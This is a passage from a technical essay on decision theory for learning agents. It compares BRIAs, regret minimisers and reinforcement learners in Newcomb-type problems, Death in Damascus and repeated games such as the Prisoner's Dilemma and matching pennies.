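A BRIA also doesn't have to hold anything like a consistent set of probabilities. A logical inductor's prices obey the rules of probability in the limit, so the prices of a statement and its negation eventually add up to \$1. A BRIA states only one estimate per round, for the option it takes. If it regularly paid 60 cents for each of two bets of which exactly one pays \$1, it would lose 20 cents on every pair. The guarantee for options with a certain payoff rules out doing this indefinitely, but a BRIA may still price the two bets inconsistently in any particular round.

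Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified criterion could imply the kind of coherence that logical inductors have. They also conjecture that one could build a BRIA from a logical inductor by adding random or pseudo-random choices.

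## Should a theory of choice require randomisation?

A BRIA's guarantees for sure payoffs and lotteries don't depend on randomising. A regret minimiser has to randomise, and an agent built on logical induction has to explore in rounds it can't predict. Oesterheld and colleagues think that a theory of rational choice should not require randomisation. They argue that such a theory would depend on a source of randomness the agent may not have, and that an agent with low regret can still get low reward.

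### Regret without a coin

An agent without an unpredictable coin can't have low regret in the Simplified Adversarial Offer. Suppose it takes the sure 1/2 in a fraction $f$ of the rounds, which earns it $f/2$ per round. The risky option would have paid 1 in exactly those rounds, so always taking it would have earned $f$ on the same rewards. Always taking the sure option would have earned 1/2. The regret per round is therefore

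$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\,f\right)-\tfrac f2,$$

which is lowest at $f=1/2$, where it equals 1/4. The agent with the lowest regret earns only 1/4 per round. An agent that takes the sure 1/2 every time earns twice as much and has twice the regret.

An independent coin solves this problem, and Oesterheld and colleagues concede that artificial agents nearly always have one. They still object to relying on it, because they think a theory of choice should assume as little as possible about the decisions an agent will face, and one can imagine agents without a coin. They find it odd for a theory of learning to depend on such cases being rare or unimportant at present.

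### Low regret, low reward

The other argument grants the agent a perfect coin. It uses a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor knows the probability $p$ that the agent will one-box. One-boxing pays $1/4+p/2$, and two-boxing pays $p/4$ more than that. The agent's expected reward is

$$\frac14+\frac p2+\frac{p(1-p)}4,$$

because it collects the extra $p/4$ with probability $1-p$. Always two-boxing would have earned $1/4+3p/4$ on the same rewards, so the regret is

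$$\left(\frac14+\frac{3p}4\right)-\left(\frac14+\frac p2+\frac{p(1-p)}4\right)=\frac{p^2}4 .$$

| Probability of one-boxing, $p$ | One-boxing pays | Two-boxing pays | Agent earns | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 5/8 | 9/16 | 1/16 |
| 1 | 3/4 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

Reward and regret both rise with $p$. To bring its average regret to zero, an agent must two-box in nearly every round, and so earn 1/4 when it could have earned 3/4 by one-boxing. Two-boxing still has lower regret if we measure regret as the best fixed option's reward divided by the agent's, since this ratio is 1 for a two-boxer and 4/3 for a one-boxer.

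If one-boxing and two-boxing both pay $1/4+p/2$, regret is zero whatever the agent does, so a Hannan-consistent agent may earn anything from 1/4 to 3/4.

Oesterheld and colleagues also mention problems in which the agent does best by choosing an option with a small probability. Suppose option A gives a reward of 1 if the agent's probability of taking it is at most 10%, and 0 otherwise, while option B always gives 1/2. Taking A with probability 10% gives an average reward of $0.1+0.45=0.55$ per round. But A would have given 1 in every round, so the regret is 0.45 per round. The agent can eliminate this regret only by taking A with probability above 10% in about half the rounds, so that A's average reward is no higher than B's. The agent's own average reward then falls to about 0.5.

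### Ratifiable policies

A policy is ratifiable if every act it might pick has the highest expected reward, given that the agent follows that policy. According to Skyrms's *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (1990), Richard Jeffrey introduced the idea because Newcomb's problem had convinced him that the best act isn't always the one with the highest expected utility given that one takes it.

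The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives an example of an act that isn't ratifiable. The chooser thinks a white box is equally likely to hold a million dollars or one dollar, so opening it seems worth \$500,000.50. But a chooser who picks it would learn that the predictor had almost certainly put one dollar in it and a thousand in the black box. In the early 1980s, a popular response to such cases was to add a ratifiability requirement to causal decision theory.

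In the version of Newcomb's problem that Bell and colleagues use, two-boxing always yields 5 more than one-boxing, so the only ratifiable policy is to two-box every time. In Death in Damascus, a problem that Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in the 1970s, the only ratifiable policy is to randomise. The agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death has already gone to the city where he expects to find the agent tomorrow. Surviving is worth 10 and dying 0. If Death knows only the probability $p$ that the agent stays, and picks Damascus with that probability, staying is worth $10(1-p)$ on average and fleeing is worth $10p$. These are equal only at $p=1/2$.

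A problem can also have several ratifiable policies, some much worse than others. Suppose the agent and an opponent with the same policy each pick $a$ or $b$. If both pick $a$, the agent gets 2; if both pick $b$, it gets 1; otherwise it gets nothing. Always picking $a$ and always picking $b$ are both ratifiable. Picking $a$ with probability 1/3 is too, although it earns only 2/3 on average.

Ratifiability and regret are closely related. Let $R(a,\pi)$ be the expected reward of act $a$ when the agent follows policy $\pi$. An agent that sticks to $\pi$ has an expected regret per round of

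$$\max_a R(a,\pi)-\sum_a \pi(a)\,R(a,\pi).$$

The sum averages the rewards of the acts that $\pi$ uses, so the difference is zero exactly when all of those acts are best. A fixed policy therefore has zero regret if and only if it is ratifiable. The objection that zero regret can lower the agent's reward therefore also applies to ratifiability.

### What ordinary learners converge to

Bell and colleagues studied learners that estimate each act's value and mostly take the act with the highest estimate. Many standard reinforcement learning algorithms, such as Q-learning, work this way. Suppose such a learner ends up taking only the acts with the highest estimates, and its estimates become accurate if its policy converges. Bell and colleagues prove that the policy can then converge only to a ratifiable one. If another act had a higher expected reward under the final policy, the learner would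 discover this and change its behaviour. They also prove that a ratifiable policy exists if rewards change continuously with the policy.

In Newcomb's problem, a learner of this kind can settle only on two-boxing, which earns 5 instead of 10, because the predictor does not foresee its exploration. The logical inductor in Garrabrant's version fails for the same reason. Bell and colleagues note that if the predictor foresaw each act with some fixed accuracy, a learner would face an ordinary problem. A BRIA that uses no coin meets this condition, because anyone who can read its policy also knows its next act, even when that act is a test. An unpredictable coin can therefore make an agent worse off.

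A learner that stops exploring only has to meet a weaker condition, that all the acts it still uses have the same payoff. Every pure policy, including one-boxing, meets this condition. But even the weaker condition can rule out the best policy. In another of Bell and colleagues' examples, the payoff of $a_1$ is always 1 more than that of $a_2$, and both payoffs drop by $100(p-1/2)^2$, where $p$ is the probability of $a_1$. The best policy is $p=0.505$, which yields about 0.50. The only ratifiable policy is to take $a_1$ every time, which yields −24.

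### Learners that never settle

Some learners can't reach the ratifiable policy even when it is the best one. An "ε-greedy" learner takes the act with the highest estimated payoff, but tries another with a small probability ε. In Death in Damascus it never mixes evenly, so it can't converge. If ε is 1%, it is always 99% likely to be in one city, and its payoff averages about 0.2 when it could average 5.

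"Softmax" learners can mix more evenly. They pick each act with a probability proportional to $e^{Q/\beta}$, where $Q$ is its estimated value and $\beta$, the "temperature", falls slowly to zero. Bell and colleagues constructed the Repellor Problem to show that these learners can fail too. It has three acts in a circle, and the expected reward of $a_i$ is

$$\pi(a_{i+1})+4\cdot13^3\,\pi(a_i)\prod_{j}\left(\pi(a_j)-\tfrac14\right),$$

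where the agent gets the second term only while all three probabilities are at least 1/4. The only ratifiable policy is to mix evenly, which earns about 2.03.

Suppose the learner is close to that policy, with probabilities of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32. The three acts then yield rewards of about 2.05, 1.94 and 1.92. The act it takes most often yields the most, so the learner takes it even more often and moves away from the even mixture. Once any probability falls below 1/4, the second term disappears and no policy yields more than 1/3. Bell and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, a softmax learner that keeps exploring never settles on a policy here.

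Their simulations had more mixed results. In one version of Death in Damascus, an agent that meets Death in Aleppo gets 5 instead of 0. The best policy, which is also the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, which earns 6.67 on average. Bell and colleagues set the temperature in round $n$ to $n^{-\alpha}$ and counted a run as a success if the learner valued Aleppo at 5.5 or more after 5,000 rounds, compared with the 5 an agent gets by always going there. They ran at least 20,000 simulations for each value of $\alpha$. The learners reliably found the best policy if the temperature fell slowly enough, and the success rate had a kink at $\alpha=0.5$.

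Learning seems to fail in a form of rock-paper-scissors where a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10, against an opponent that uses the learner's own policy. In five runs each, softmax and ε-greedy learners kept switching between moves, and the ε-greedy learners' swings grew longer over time. Bell and colleagues conjecture that neither kind converges.

Even if a policy never settles, the share of rounds in which the agent takes each act may settle. For learners that end up almost deterministic at any given time, such as ε-greedy ones, Bell and colleagues prove that acts with lasting shares must all yield the same reward when the agent takes one of them all the time. Death in Damascus allows lasting shares for both cities, because always staying and always fleeing both yield 0.

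### The best policy and the zero-regret policy

The table compares the two standards for an agent that sticks to one policy and has a private coin.

| Problem | Best policy | Earns | Zero-regret policy | Earns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newcomb's problem | Always one-box | 10 | Always two-box | 5 |
| Oesterheld and colleagues' variant | Always one-box | 3/4 | Always two-box | 1/4 |
| Death in Damascus | Mix evenly | 5 | Mix evenly | 5 |
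| Simplified Adversarial Offer | Take the sure 1/2 with probability 3/4 | 9/16 | Take the sure 1/2 with probability 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Rock-paper-scissors with costly losses | Always make the same move | 0 | Mix evenly | −3 |

In Newcomb's problem, an agent that one-boxes with probability $p$ earns $10p^2+(1-p)(5+10p)=5+5p$ on average. With the same rewards, two-boxing would have earned $5+10p$, so the regret is $5p$. Regret is therefore zero only at $p=0$, although reward is highest at $p=1$.

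In Death in Damascus, an agent that stays with probability $p$ earns $20p(1-p)$, which is highest at $p=1/2$. When $p$ is above 1/2, choosing the better city would earn $10p$, so the regret is $10p(2p-1)$, which is positive. By symmetry, the regret is also positive when $p$ is below 1/2.

For the Simplified Adversarial Offer, suppose the predictor runs the agent's program once, with a separate coin. If the agent takes the sure 1/2 with probability $s$, the risky option pays $s$ on average, and the agent earns

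$$\frac s2+(1-s)\,s=\frac{3s}2-s^2 .$$

This is highest at $s=3/4$, where it equals 9/16. The regret is $s(s-\tfrac12)$ if $s$ is above 1/2 and $(\tfrac12-s)(1-s)$ if it is below, so only a fair coin brings it to zero. A regret minimiser therefore has to randomise here, but it earns only 1/2, which the agent could get without randomising. Randomising with $s=3/4$ earns more but has a regret of 3/16.

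In the last row, the opponent has the same policy as the agent, so the agent wins and loses equally often. If it wins with probability $w$, its expected payoff is $w-10w=-9w$. An agent that always plays rock draws every time, but it has regret because paper would have beaten the opponent's rock.

### Coins on the menu

Death in Damascus is a problem for the BRIA criterion as well. If the only options are the two cities and Death foresees the agent's choice, a BRIA gets 0 in every round and still satisfies the criterion. Choosing by coin flip would raise its average to 5.

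The agent can get that benefit without being required to randomise if coins are among its options. Icard similarly lets the agent choose from all probability distributions over its acts. Suppose the Simplified Adversarial Offer has a third option, a coin that selects the sure 1/2 with probability 3/4 and the risky option otherwise. The predictor always foresees which of the three options the agent takes, but may or may not foresee how the coin lands.

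| Option the agent takes | Average pay if the predictor can't foresee the toss | Average pay if it can |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The sure 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The risky option | 0 | 0 |
| The coin | 9/16 | 3/8 |

If the predictor can't foresee the toss, the coin is a lottery with a mean reward of 9/16. By the theorem on lotteries, a BRIA must then average at least 9/16 in the long run. Only the coin has an average reward that high, so the BRIA takes it in nearly every round. The hypothesis that leads it to do so is "take the coin and promise 0.56", which earns slightly more than it promises.

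If the predictor can foresee the toss, the risky option pays 0 whenever the coin selects it, and tossing the coin yields only $\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac38$ on average. The same hypothesis then falls short by about 0.19 per test. The agent still averages at least 1/2, by the theorem on guaranteed payoffs, so it takes the sure option in nearly every round. The same holds if the predictor punishes the agent for tossing a coin at all.

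This is an inference from two of Oesterheld and colleagues' theorems, not a result in their paper. It means a BRIA doesn't have to know in advance whether its coin is private, because it can find out by testing the coin. Adding the coin to the agent's options still doesn't give it both high reward and low regret. While the agent uses the coin, the risky option would have given a reward of 3/4 on the same predictions, so the regret is still 3/16.

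The result holds only if the agent is offered a finite menu that includes suitable coins. If the menu has only coins whose probabilities are multiples of a tenth, for example, the best of them yields 0.56. As with one-boxing, the predictor must also predict correctly which option the agent takes, even in rare tests.

### Paying for a coin

Arif Ahmed argued against causal decision theory using a version of Death in Damascus in which the agent can pay a small fee to let a coin choose the city. Death can't foresee the toss. A causal decision theorist who thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city expects an even chance of survival without the coin, and so sees no reason to pay.

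*Dicing with death*, a commentary on Ahmed's argument, replies, much as Neal does with his button, that the agent may waver until something other than reasoning breaks the tie. How well this works depends on what Death can foresee:

| Death can foresee | Causal theorist, left undecided | Evidential theorist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | 5 | 5 minus the fee |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
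| Only the tie-break | 0 | 5 minus the fee |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Ahmed's argument depends on the third row. *Dicing with death* argues that causal decision theory doesn't really recommend staying undecided there, since an undecided agent is sure to meet Death and would prefer any definite choice. But no definite choice is stable either. An agent certain that it will pay for the coin would rather go straight to Aleppo and save the fee. The commentary suggests that decision theory may give no recommendation in this case, or may need an extra rule, and that by one natural measure paying for the coin is the best of the unstable choices.

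A BRIA that faces the third row repeatedly avoids this difficulty. Going straight to Aleppo earns 0 whenever the agent tries it, because Death foresees that choice. Flipping the coin earns 5 minus the fee on average, so the agent learns to pay any fee below 5. Someone who thinks the agent should hold Death's location fixed when comparing options will see paying the fee as a mistake the agent has learned to repeat.

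### Is randomness cheap enough to assume?

Machines can generate independent randomness very easily, so there may seem to be little harm in a theory that assumes it. Neal also objects to rules that forbid randomising. Nozick stipulated that the predictor would leave the opaque box empty if the chooser randomised, which Neal finds as arbitrary as leaving it empty whenever the chooser's reasoning involves logarithms.

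But software can be copied along with its source of randomness. Cooper and colleagues describe an Adversarial Offer in which the seller predicts the buyer by simulating him. If the simulated buyer takes neither box, she puts the \$3 in one chosen at random. A buyer with a private coin can still profit by tossing it. But if the simulation's toss always lands the same way as his, he buys the empty box every time and loses \$1. Declining would be better, but it is unstable under causal decision theory, because a buyer who expects to decline thinks each box is worth \$1.50, more than its \$1 price.

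How much this matters in practice depends on how often those who predict an AI system can run it with the same random numbers, which is an empirical question. If they rarely can, it is safe for most purposes to assume that the agent has a coin they can't predict. Oesterheld and colleagues' objection to making a theory depend on this assumption would still stand, as would their Newcomb variant, in which the agent's coin works perfectly.

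### Is reward the right standard?

A two-boxer can accept every number in the Newcomb variant and still reject the conclusion. On this view, the one-boxer earns more only because the predictor left more for it, and each agent should take as much as it can of what is there. Only the two-boxer does this, and regret measures how well an agent does it. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that the right choice in Newcomb's problem is controversial, but consider it undesirable for a theory to require an agent to minimise its reward.

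Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, argues that higher average returns in one problem don't show which theory is right. In his example, a fair coin lands and only the chooser sees it. The chooser says "Up" or "Down". A demon that has predicted the chooser's strategy then guesses how the coin landed, and gains by guessing correctly. The chooser's payoffs are:

| Coin | Chooser says | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
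| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

On heads, any theory recommends "Up". On tails, an evidential decision theorist expects the demon to have foreseen the choice. Saying "Down" would then reveal how the coin landed and yield 44, while saying "Up" would leave the demon guessing at random and yield 34 on average. So the evidential theorist says "Down" on tails and averages 42 overall. Dmitri Gallow's version of causal decision theory recommends "Up" either way, so the demon learns nothing about the coin and the average is $(40+400+40+28)/4=127$.

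If the 400 were replaced by a number below 60, the evidential theorist would do better. But that number can't matter to a choice made after tails, which is the only choice on which the two theories differ. Weatherson therefore takes the example as a reason to distrust such comparisons, not as an argument against evidential decision theory.

The example also affects the case for BRIAs. A BRIA that sees the coin before it chooses would presumably average 42 too, because when it tests the promise of 44 for saying "Down" on tails, it gets 44. It learns which choice brings the most reward given the coin it has seen, and those choices needn't form the best strategy for heads and tails together.

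Oesterheld and Conitzer agree that no theory can earn the most in every problem, since a problem could reward agents simply for using some other theory. They think it counts more against a theory if its agent loses money when it could have walked away. A regret minimiser with a private coin avoids this. If walking away always pays a fixed amount, an agent with no regret about not walking away has earned at least that much on average. In the Newcomb variant, a regret minimiser misses a larger reward but is not exploited, so the variant is a weaker objection than it first appears.

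More examples comparing payoffs are unlikely to settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether to hold the prediction fixed when comparing acts. Neal thinks the answer depends on how the predictor works. He recommends taking both boxes if it relies on statistics about similar people, but only one if it simulates the chooser's thoughts, even on causal grounds, because the chooser may be the simulation. Bell and colleagues expect that a predictor with an agent's source code could estimate the agent's choice probabilities by running the code many times, which is closer to simulation. If Neal's distinction carries over to programs, the objection to regret is strongest for AI systems whose code others can run.

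### Does policy regret help?

Policy regret compares what the agent earned with what it would have earned by actually following an alternative, so it avoids the trouble with Newcomb's problem. In Oesterheld and colleagues' variant, always one-boxing has no policy regret, and always two-boxing has a policy regret of 1/2 per round.

Policy regret helps less where a coin is valuable. In Death in Damascus, always staying and always fleeing both earn 0, so an agent that dies in every round has no policy regret. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, the best fixed option earns 1/2, so an agent may use the 3/4 coin but needn't. To require the better policies, one has to include mixed policies among the alternatives, just as one has to include coins among a BRIA's options.

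The agent that Aryal and colleagues built does compare mixed policies, and it also found the best policy in both versions of Death in Damascus and in the coordination problem with $a$ and $b$. But as in their Newcomb experiment, it had nothing to learn. Bell and colleagues suggest having a learner predict its reward as a function of its policy, but say it is not yet clear how practical this would be.

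No algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against every opponent, so a learner should be judged by whether it can achieve low policy regret against realistic predictors. This is easy if the predictor reacts only to the current round and foresees which coin the agent picks. Each coin then has a fixed average payoff, and even Exp3 will find the best one on the menu by trial and error. It is harder if the predictor knows only how likely the agent is to pick each coin. The predictor then can't foresee the agent's experiments, and their results can mislead the agent just as unforeseen two-boxing misleads a learner in Newcomb's problem.

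## What happens when such agents play against each other

The predictors in the earlier problems followed fixed rules. In a game, an agent's reward depends on both its own move and the move of another agent, which may be learning too. Oesterheld and colleagues consider two BRIAs that play the same game round after round. Each agent's options are its possible moves, and it still tries only to get the highest reward in the current round.

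Their main result about games concerns correlated play, which means a frequency for every pair of moves. For example, both players might choose left in half the rounds and right in the other half, which they couldn't do by tossing separate coins. The result also uses a player's pure maximin value,

$$\max_{a_i}\;\min_{a_{-i}}\;u_i(a_i,a_{-i}),$$

where $u_i$ is player $i$'s reward, $a_i$ its own move and $a_{-i}$ the other player's. To find this value, take the lowest reward each of the player's moves could bring, and pick the highest of these.

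Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if a correlated play gives each player more than its pure maximin value on average, then some pair of BRIAs will settle arbitrarily close to that play, whatever sets of hypotheses the players have to cover. They also prove that if two BRIAs cover at least the very simplest hypotheses, neither averages less than its pure maximin value in the long run. Game theorists call results of this type folk theorems, after a similar result for repeated games that was common knowledge in the field before anyone published it.

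### What the theorem allows in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Let the rewards in the Prisoner's Dilemma be as follows:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent cooperates | 2/3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 1 | 1/3 |

Defecting yields 1/3 more than cooperating whatever the other agent does, and it guarantees at least 1/3, the pure maximin value. The hypothesis "defect and promise 1/3" therefore always earns at least what it promises, and a BRIA must average at least 1/3 for the same reason that it must average at least 1/2 in the Simplified Adversarial Offer.

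Above that limit, almost anything is possible. Two BRIAs can settle arbitrarily close to any of these patterns:

| Pattern of play | Agent 1 averages | Agent 2 averages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both always cooperate | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| They take turns defecting while the other cooperates | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Agent 1 always cooperates, agent 2 defects in 45% of rounds | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| Both defect in 99% of rounds and cooperate in the rest | 0.34 | 0.34 |

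### How the proof keeps defection from paying

A BRIA can keep cooperating with an agent that nearly always cooperates, even though the hypothesis "defect and promise 0.9" then looks correct. The BRIA may keep rejecting that hypothesis only if the hypothesis has a bad record. The proof ensures a bad record by having the other agent defect whenever a test takes place.

The two agents share a random signal that no hypothesis can predict. Oesterheld and colleagues use true randomness here for simplicity, and say that a suitable pseudo-random sequence would also work. To keep both agents cooperating, the signal might divide the rounds like this:

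| Share of rounds | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Who runs tests | Agent 1 gets | Agent 2 gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 96% | Cooperates | Cooperates | Nobody | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1% | Cooperates | Defects | Agent 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1% | Defects | Defects | Agent 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1% | Defects | Cooperates | Agent 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1% | Defects | Defects | Agent 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Each agent averages about 0.657, so if each always estimates 0.34, neither overestimates. When it is an agent's turn to run tests, it tests every hypothesis that recommends its current move and promises more than 0.34. "Defect and promise 0.9" gets 1/3 in each test, so its record falls by about 0.57 each time. The record of "Defect and promise 0.35" falls by only about 0.02 per test, but repeated tests still send it to minus infinity. Hypotheses that recommend cooperating get 0 in their tests. Every hypothesis that keeps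 promising more than the agent's estimate therefore ends up with a bad record, and both agents are BRIAs. Making the tests rarer can bring play arbitrarily close to constant cooperation.

An estimate of 0.34 is far too low for an agent that averages 0.657, but the proof works with any estimate above 1/3 and below 0.64. The upper limit approaches 2/3 as tests become rarer, so the agents can know almost exactly how much they earn.

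The proof depends on when the tests take place. The agent rejects "cooperate and promise 0.65", although cooperating yields a reward of 2/3 in 96% of all rounds. Those rounds don't count against the rejection because the agent doesn't list them as tests.

The hypotheses must not be able to predict the signal. If one could, it might recommend defecting and promise 0.9 in ordinary rounds and 0 in testing rounds. It would then outpromise the agent only when the other agent was about to cooperate. A test in one of those rounds would give a reward of 1, and tests in the other rounds couldn't lower its record, so the agent would have no reason to reject it.

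### Tests at random moments

Suppose instead that an agent's tests of defecting fall at random, without regard to what the other agent is doing. In this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating costs the agent 1/3 and gives the other agent 2/3. If the agent cooperates in a fraction $g$ of rounds and the other in a fraction $f$, the agent therefore averages

$$\frac13-\frac g3+\frac{2f}3 .$$

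The other agent also cooperates in a fraction $f$ of the tests, so defecting in them earns $\tfrac13+\tfrac{2f}3$ on average. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises slightly less than this keeps its promise. With $f=0.96$, for instance, "defect and promise 0.9" would earn 0.973 per test, and its record would keep rising. The agent must therefore average at least $\tfrac13+\tfrac{2f}3$, which is possible only if $g=0$. If the other agent also tests at random moments, both end up defecting and get 1/3.

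The same reasoning applies to any game in which the frequencies of the other player's moves converge. An agent that tests each move on a fair sample of the other's play must earn at least what the best fixed move would have earned against that play. It therefore has no regret in the long run, even though the BRIA criterion is not defined in terms of regret.

### What regret minimisers do

Two regret minimisers can't keep cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because every round of cooperation adds to an agent's regret, as it did against tit-for-tat. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations of Socially Rational Agents* (2024) notes that mutual defection is the only outcome of this game in which neither player has positive regret. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that players also end up defecting under fictitious play, a learning rule in which each player best responds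 to how often the other has chosen each action in the past.

In other games, the combined play of regret minimisers approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a pattern of play in which no player would gain on average by switching to one fixed move in every round, which is what having no regret means. The condition for a correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann defined in 1974, is stricter. If a device drew a pair of moves from the pattern and privately showed each player their own, no player could gain on average by playing a different one. A traffic light works this way, since a driver who sees green does best to go because the cross traffic sees red. Learners approach correlated equilibria if they also have no regret about replacing one move with another wherever they played it, such as playing right whenever they played left.

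Neither kind of equilibrium has to be good for the players. Even if two Hannan-consistent players would both do best by choosing A together, they may both settle on B, because neither can gain by switching alone.

Constant cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is not an equilibrium of either kind, so the theorem about BRIAs allows outcomes that regret minimisers can't reach.

### Why repetition doesn't explain the result

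In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, players who care about the future can cooperate because each threatens to punish the other. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects for ever. Defecting gains 1/3 now and loses 1/3 in every later round. If each round counts $\delta$ times as much as the one before, the loss is worth

$$\frac13\left(\delta+\delta^2+\delta^3+\cdots\right)=\frac13\cdot\frac{\delta}{1-\delta},$$

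so cooperating is at least as good as defecting when $\delta$ is 1/2 or more.

This can't work for a BRIA, for which $\delta$ is in effect zero. If the other agent punished a defection in the next round, the record of the hypothesis that recommended defecting would include the reward of 1 but not the punishment. In the proof, the other agent defects in the same round as the test, so the record includes the low reward.

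Leike and colleagues give an example with learners who do look ahead. The players consider only policies of cooperating until a certain round, or until the other player defects, and defecting from then on. Two Bayesian players who each give every such policy some probability end up in a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, in which neither could gain by changing its policy alone. They either cooperate for ever or both defect from some round on. This follows from a theorem of Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer (1993), which requires each player to give some probability to the other's actual policy. That condition can fail if the players also consider tit-for-tat possible, because the best policy may no longer be one that they consider.

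Leike and colleagues used reflective oracles to meet the condition for a very large class of policies. They proved that players who use Thompson sampling come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium in any computable environment, even if they don't know the environment at the start. No such theorem holds for BRIAs in general, since they can cooperate in a game whose only single-round Nash equilibrium is mutual defection.

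### Matching pennies

The pure maximin value can be a very low standard. In matching pennies, suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss 0. The opponent can beat whichever side a player shows, so each player's pure maximin value is 0.

The theorem therefore allows agent 1 to win only about one round in a hundred. For example, agent 1 could always estimate 0.005. Whenever it tests a hypothesis that promises more than this, the shared signal tells agent 2 which side agent 1 will show, and agent 2 wins the round. The hypothesis "show heads and promise 0.4" then earns 0.4 less than it promised in every test. So agent 1 meets the BRIA criterion even though it loses almost every round.

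A regret minimiser with a private coin does much better. In each round, exactly one of heads and tails would have won, so the better of "always heads" and "always tails" would have won at least half the rounds. A player with no regret therefore averages at least 1/2. If both players are regret minimisers, both average exactly 1/2, because their rewards add up to 1.

The difference comes from the kind of maximin value that each criterion secures. If a player can mix its moves and the opponent can't foresee the result, tossing a fair coin guarantees 1/2 on average. This is the player's mixed maximin value. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an opponent who also mixes can hold the player's average to that value. Without mixing, what the player can guarantee here differs from what the opponent can hold it to, because a player who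 must show a side first can secure only 0, while one who sees the other's side first can always get 1.

A BRIA can also secure an average of at least 1/2 if one of its options is to toss a private coin and show how it lands. That option is a lottery with a mean of 1/2 whatever the other player does, so the theorem on lotteries applies. With a suitable range of coins, a BRIA can get close to its mixed maximin value in any game.

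In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who randomises still can't guarantee more than 1/3, because defecting is better against either move.

### How likely is cooperation?

The theorem shows only that suitable pairs of BRIAs exist. Two BRIAs built separately, or two of the auctions that Oesterheld and colleagues use to construct BRIAs, may not behave like such a pair. The pair in the proof has a shared signal and a joint plan for punishing whatever either agent tests, and the BRIA criterion requires neither.

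Oesterheld discussed this with Filan, the host of AXRP. The clearest case for cooperation is a deterministic BRIA that plays an exact copy of itself. In a symmetric game the two see the same history, so they always make the same move. The agent therefore gets 2/3 when it cooperates and 1/3 when it defects. The hypothesis "cooperate and promise 2/3" always delivers what it promises, so the agent must cooperate in nearly every round. A hypothesis that promises 1 for defecting can't succeed, because the copy defects at the same time.

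Small differences between the agents may be enough to prevent this. Oesterheld's example is a hypothesis that uses a pixel in the agent's view of a wall to decide whether to recommend defecting. If the copy's corresponding hypothesis receives a different pixel, the two no longer defect together, and defecting can yield a reward of 1. A hypothesis that can toss its own coin has the same effect.

In Oesterheld's experiments, the agents generally learned to defect. However, the hypotheses were fairly simple, and none included a way to coordinate with a hypothesis in the other agent. The criterion allows additions such as letting hypotheses request tests at particular times, so that tests in the two agents coincide. Oesterheld told Filan that he was still unsure whether agents could reach cooperation without somebody tuning them to be nearly exact copies. On this evidence, agents that nobody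 has designed to cooperate seem more likely to defect.

Oesterheld and colleagues write in their conclusion that they used the theory to justify Nash equilibrium play. The folk theorem doesn't justify it, since it allows almost every outcome above the pure maximin values, whether or not that outcome is an equilibrium. Oesterheld told Filan that versions of the paper differ in their results, and that one version derives Nash equilibrium under certain assumptions. The version with the folk theorem leaves open whether the frequencies of BRIAs' moves converge to mixed Nash equilibria or to correlated equilibria.

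### Cooperation through self-prediction

The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* can learn to cooperate because they predict their own moves as well as everything else, so an agent can treat its own move as evidence about what a similar agent will do. In a correlated equilibrium, by contrast, a player who considers departing from its advice assumes that the other player will still follow its own.

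In one example, two of these agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly and care only about the current round. They are identical but don't know it. Each initially assigns probability $\alpha$ to the other being an exact copy, and otherwise assumes the other's policy was drawn independently from a broad range of policies.

With the payoffs above, cooperating gains the agent 1/3 if the other is a copy and loses it 1/3 if not. The agent therefore cooperates once it thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy. If $\alpha$ is small, both agents start by defecting, and every round in which they make the same move is evidence that they are copies. Let $m_k$ be the prior probability that a policy from the range defects $k$ times in a row against a defector. After $k$ rounds of mutual defection, the probability that the other is a copy is

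$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,m_k}.$$

If $\alpha=0.1$, this exceeds 1/2 as soon as $m_k$ falls below 1/9, and the agents cooperate from then on. But if policies that always defect against a defector make up 1/9 or more of the range, $m_k$ never falls that low and the agents never cooperate.

The outcome thus depends on the agents' initial beliefs. The paper argues for a high $\alpha$ because simpler worlds deserve more probability, and a world with two identical agents takes about half as long to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. This argument applies to agents that are copies or close relatives. It gives an agent little reason to cooperate with an unfamiliar agent whose moves have already differed from its own.

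An agent that doesn't model itself could come to cooperate in the same way if it believed that its environment copies its moves. That belief would be false, because the other player moves at the same time and so can't copy it. A BRIA can learn to cooperate with an exact copy without either belief, just by finding out how much reward each move brings.

Beliefs about moves that an agent never makes can also sustain very bad play. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that when agents have to learn their rewards as well as each other's behaviour, suitable beliefs can make any deterministic policies stable. For example, an agent might always cooperate with a defector and get 0 every time because it is convinced that defecting would be a disaster. A BRIA can't get stuck like this, because its average reward must be at least 1/3.

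## What a guarantee about long-run averages leaves out

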